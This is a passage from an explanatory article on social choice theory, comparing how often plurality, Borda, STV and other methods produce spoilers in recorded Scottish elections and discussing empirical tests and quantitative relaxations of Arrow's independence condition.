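| Method | Elections with a spoiler | Elections where the candidate with the fewest first places was a spoiler |
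|---|---|---|
| Most first places | 105 | 27 |
| Bloc voting (one vote for each of a voter's top choices, up to the number of seats) | 66 | 36 |
| Borda count, unranked candidates get the points for the next place | 165 | 65 |
| Borda count, unranked candidates get no points | 44 | 18 |
| Instant runoff, repeated for each seat | 27 | 1 |
| Scottish STV | 49 | 9 |
| Meek STV (lowers the quota as ballots run out of names) | 24 | 1 |

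Under the Scottish method, 4.9% of elections had a spoiler, and 1.4% of the winners would have lost their seats if some losing candidate had not run. Plurality for several seats, which elects the candidates with the most first places, had spoilers in about twice as many elections. Brubach and colleagues found no link between spoilers and whether a method aims at proportional representation. Two methods did better than any in the table, with spoilers in only 4 and 6 elections. The researchers included them because they had performed well on these same ballots, so they may do less well on new data.

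Many of the changes under Scottish STV came in very close contests. Of the 66 spoilers in the 49 elections, 27 switched a seat between candidates from different parties who had finished within one percentage point of each other in the last round. In a Highland ward in 2012, a Liberal Democrat survived the second-to-last round by about a hundredth of a vote. Without a Conservative who had 65 first places, a Scottish National Party candidate would have won that seat instead. In 15 of the 66 cases, which may overlap with the close ones, the result changes only because deleting a candidate also discards the ballots that rank nobody else, and this lowers the quota.

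Some spoilers helped a candidate their supporters preferred instead of taking votes from the candidate who lost out. In 39% of the Scottish STV cases, the spoiler's first-choice voters preferred the candidate who won the seat to the one who would have won it without the spoiler. Under the version of the Borda count that gives points to unranked candidates, the figure was 94%. Profile 2 shows a similar effect, with c helping a.

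### Rearranging the ballots

Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, tested Arrow's own condition. They generated 10,000 random profiles for each setting, using two models. In *impartial culture*, every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, and in *impartial anonymous culture*, every way of dividing the electorate among the rankings is equally likely. For each pair of candidates in a profile, they generated 500 more profiles in which the same numbers of voters preferred each of the two. They counted the original profile as a violation if the collective order of the pair differed in any of these.

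With three candidates, 10,000 voters and the second model, they found violations in 76% of profiles under Ranked Pairs, 84% under the Borda count and 100% under plurality and instant runoff. With four candidates, the rate rose to 99% for Ranked Pairs and almost 100% for the Borda count. These are minimum figures because a sample of 500 random profiles can miss a reversal.

Plurality fails this test in every election, including a landslide. Suppose some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a. If the first group ranks a first and the second ranks c first, a finishes ahead of b, but if the first group ranks c first and the second ranks b first, b finishes ahead. When everybody prefers a to b, the two tie if everybody ranks c first, but a is ahead if anyone ranks a first.

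Under the Borda count with three candidates, a ballot separates a and b by one or two points. Moving the third candidate on the ballots therefore cannot change which of them scores higher if more than two thirds of voters agree about the pair, but some such change can if fewer do. An election passes the test only if more than two thirds of voters agree about every pair. The 84% figure mostly measures how often random elections contain a closer pair, and it does not mean that a third candidate decided 84% of them.

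These percentages are therefore not comparable with the 1.8% that Calia and colleagues found for the Borda count. Only the removal test measures the frequency of the event that voters complain about.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies Arrow's independence, but in the same simulations with 10,000 voters it failed to produce a ranking in 6% of elections with three candidates and 67% with six. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) proves that an independent rule can make such failures extremely rare only if it is close to an independent rule that never fails, such as a dictatorship. The distance between two rules is the probability that they give different results when every voter's ranking is random. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) proves a sharper bound. If an independent rule is at least ε away from every independent rule that never fails, it fails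 with probability at least a constant times ε³, however many voters there are.

### Measuring the size of the change

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, score a rule on a single election from 0 to 1. They delete each candidate in turn, recount, and find how many swaps of neighbours would turn the old ranking of the remaining candidates into the new one. With m candidates,

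> score = 1 − (total number of swaps) / (m(m−1)(m−2)/2).

The denominator is the number of swaps there would be if every deletion reversed the order of the remaining candidates. It is 30 for a Renfrewshire ward with five candidates in 2022. The Borda count scored 0.93 (2 swaps), plurality 0.80 (6 swaps) and STV 0.73 (8 swaps). All three rules put the same candidate first, and plurality and STV produced identical rankings before any deletion.

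Across 1,070 Scottish elections, the Borda count most often had the highest score. The score treats a swap between the last two candidates like a change of winner, so this result is compatible with Calia and colleagues' finding of slightly more spoilers under the Borda count than under instant runoff. A hiring committee that may need its third choice would care about the whole order, but voters choosing a mayor may not.

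Sana and colleagues say that a rule scores 1 on every profile if and only if it satisfies Arrow's independence. The score tests what happens when candidates are removed, so this holds only if independence also links the rankings of different slates. A rule that follows voter 1's ranking when everyone runs and voter 2's when somebody is missing satisfies Arrow's condition on each fixed slate, but it can score below 1.

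*Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* (Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński, 2024) instead measures what a group loses by obeying the condition. In its example, 51% of voters rank x first and y second, with 100 other options below, and 49% rank y first and x last. A rule that meets the condition and settles two-way contests by majority must place x above y. If each voter's satisfaction falls in equal steps from 1 for the top option to 0 for the bottom one, the average satisfaction is 0.51 with x and about 0.995 with y. The rule's *pairwise distortion* is the total satisfaction with the better option divided by the total with the option the rule prefers, which is about 1.95 here.

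In their experiments with 30 voters, using random satisfactions and real ratings of bars, orders based on Borda scores or head-to-head wins had lower average distortion than majority voting, and the advantage grew as they added options. Orders based on first places did worse. This supports Maskin's view that a third option's position carries information about strength of preference. However, the average distortion was only a few per cent above 1 for all these rules, so ignoring other options typically caused little loss. The Borda count also did worse than majority voting when voters and options lay at random points on a line, a common model of left–right politics.

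### What deleting a name assumes

Recounting recorded ballots with one candidate removed shows what the result would have been without that candidate, assuming that the same people would still have voted and ranked the others in the same order.

Incomplete ballots make this hard to judge. Across 430 elections, Calia and colleagues found that 42% of voters ranked only one candidate and 26% filled in the whole ballot. In Alaska, 21,272 people ranked only Palin. Begich's head-to-head lead of 8,408 votes over Mary Peltola excludes them because they expressed no preference between the two. Peltola would have needed about 70% of them to overturn that lead. Only about 10% of Palin's supporters who listed a second choice chose Peltola, so Palin probably was a spoiler. In a closer election, the missing preferences could change that conclusion.

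Under the Borda count, researchers must also decide how many points to give the candidates a voter leaves out. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) compares several conventions. Suppose a voter ranks three of five candidates. One convention gives them 5, 4 and 3 points and the others nothing, another gives 3, 2 and 1 and the others nothing, and a third gives 5, 4 and 3 and splits the remaining 3 points equally between the other two. In the Scottish data, changing only the convention raised the number of elections with a spoiler from 44 to 165. Scottish STV had 49, so whether the Borda count has more spoilers than STV depends on how unranked candidates are scored.

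Voters also adjust their ballots to the rule they expect. Calia and colleagues treat each first choice as a plurality vote, but plurality voters may abandon a favourite who has no chance. That would remove some spoilers, but it might create others if voters misjudged who could win. Brubach and colleagues note that their ballots come from STV elections, so their findings apply best to other proportional methods and are less reliable for bloc voting or the Borda count.

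The candidates are not a random selection either. Parties limit their nominations and candidates withdraw strategically, so recorded elections may already exclude many potential spoilers. To test this, Brubach and colleagues added an artificial clone who ranked just above a candidate on half of the ballots that listed that candidate and just below on the rest. When seats went to the candidates with the most first places, adding such a clone could make a winner lose a seat, without the clone winning one, in 793 of the 999 elections. This could not happen in any of the elections under either version of STV. Deleting losers had revealed spoilers in only 105 elections under the first-place rule, so the rule appears much less vulnerable to spoilers when parties have already avoided splitting their vote. Party primaries may not be enough to prevent vote splitting. In Pierczyński and Szufa's experiments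 with ordinary voting rules, the presence of one ally often made an alliance lose the election even after each alliance had held a primary.

Most of these studies remove one candidate at a time, so they miss elections in which the winner would change only if two or more losers left. Fox and Bruyns's definition covers the removal of any group of losers, so their spoiler rates are not directly comparable with the others.

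Recorded elections are also of little use for comparing rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle disagree only when there is no Condorcet winner, which happened in two of the 538 elections, too few to rank the rules. Simulations produce many cycles, but mostly because random ballots make every contest close, so the results depend on the assumptions about voters.
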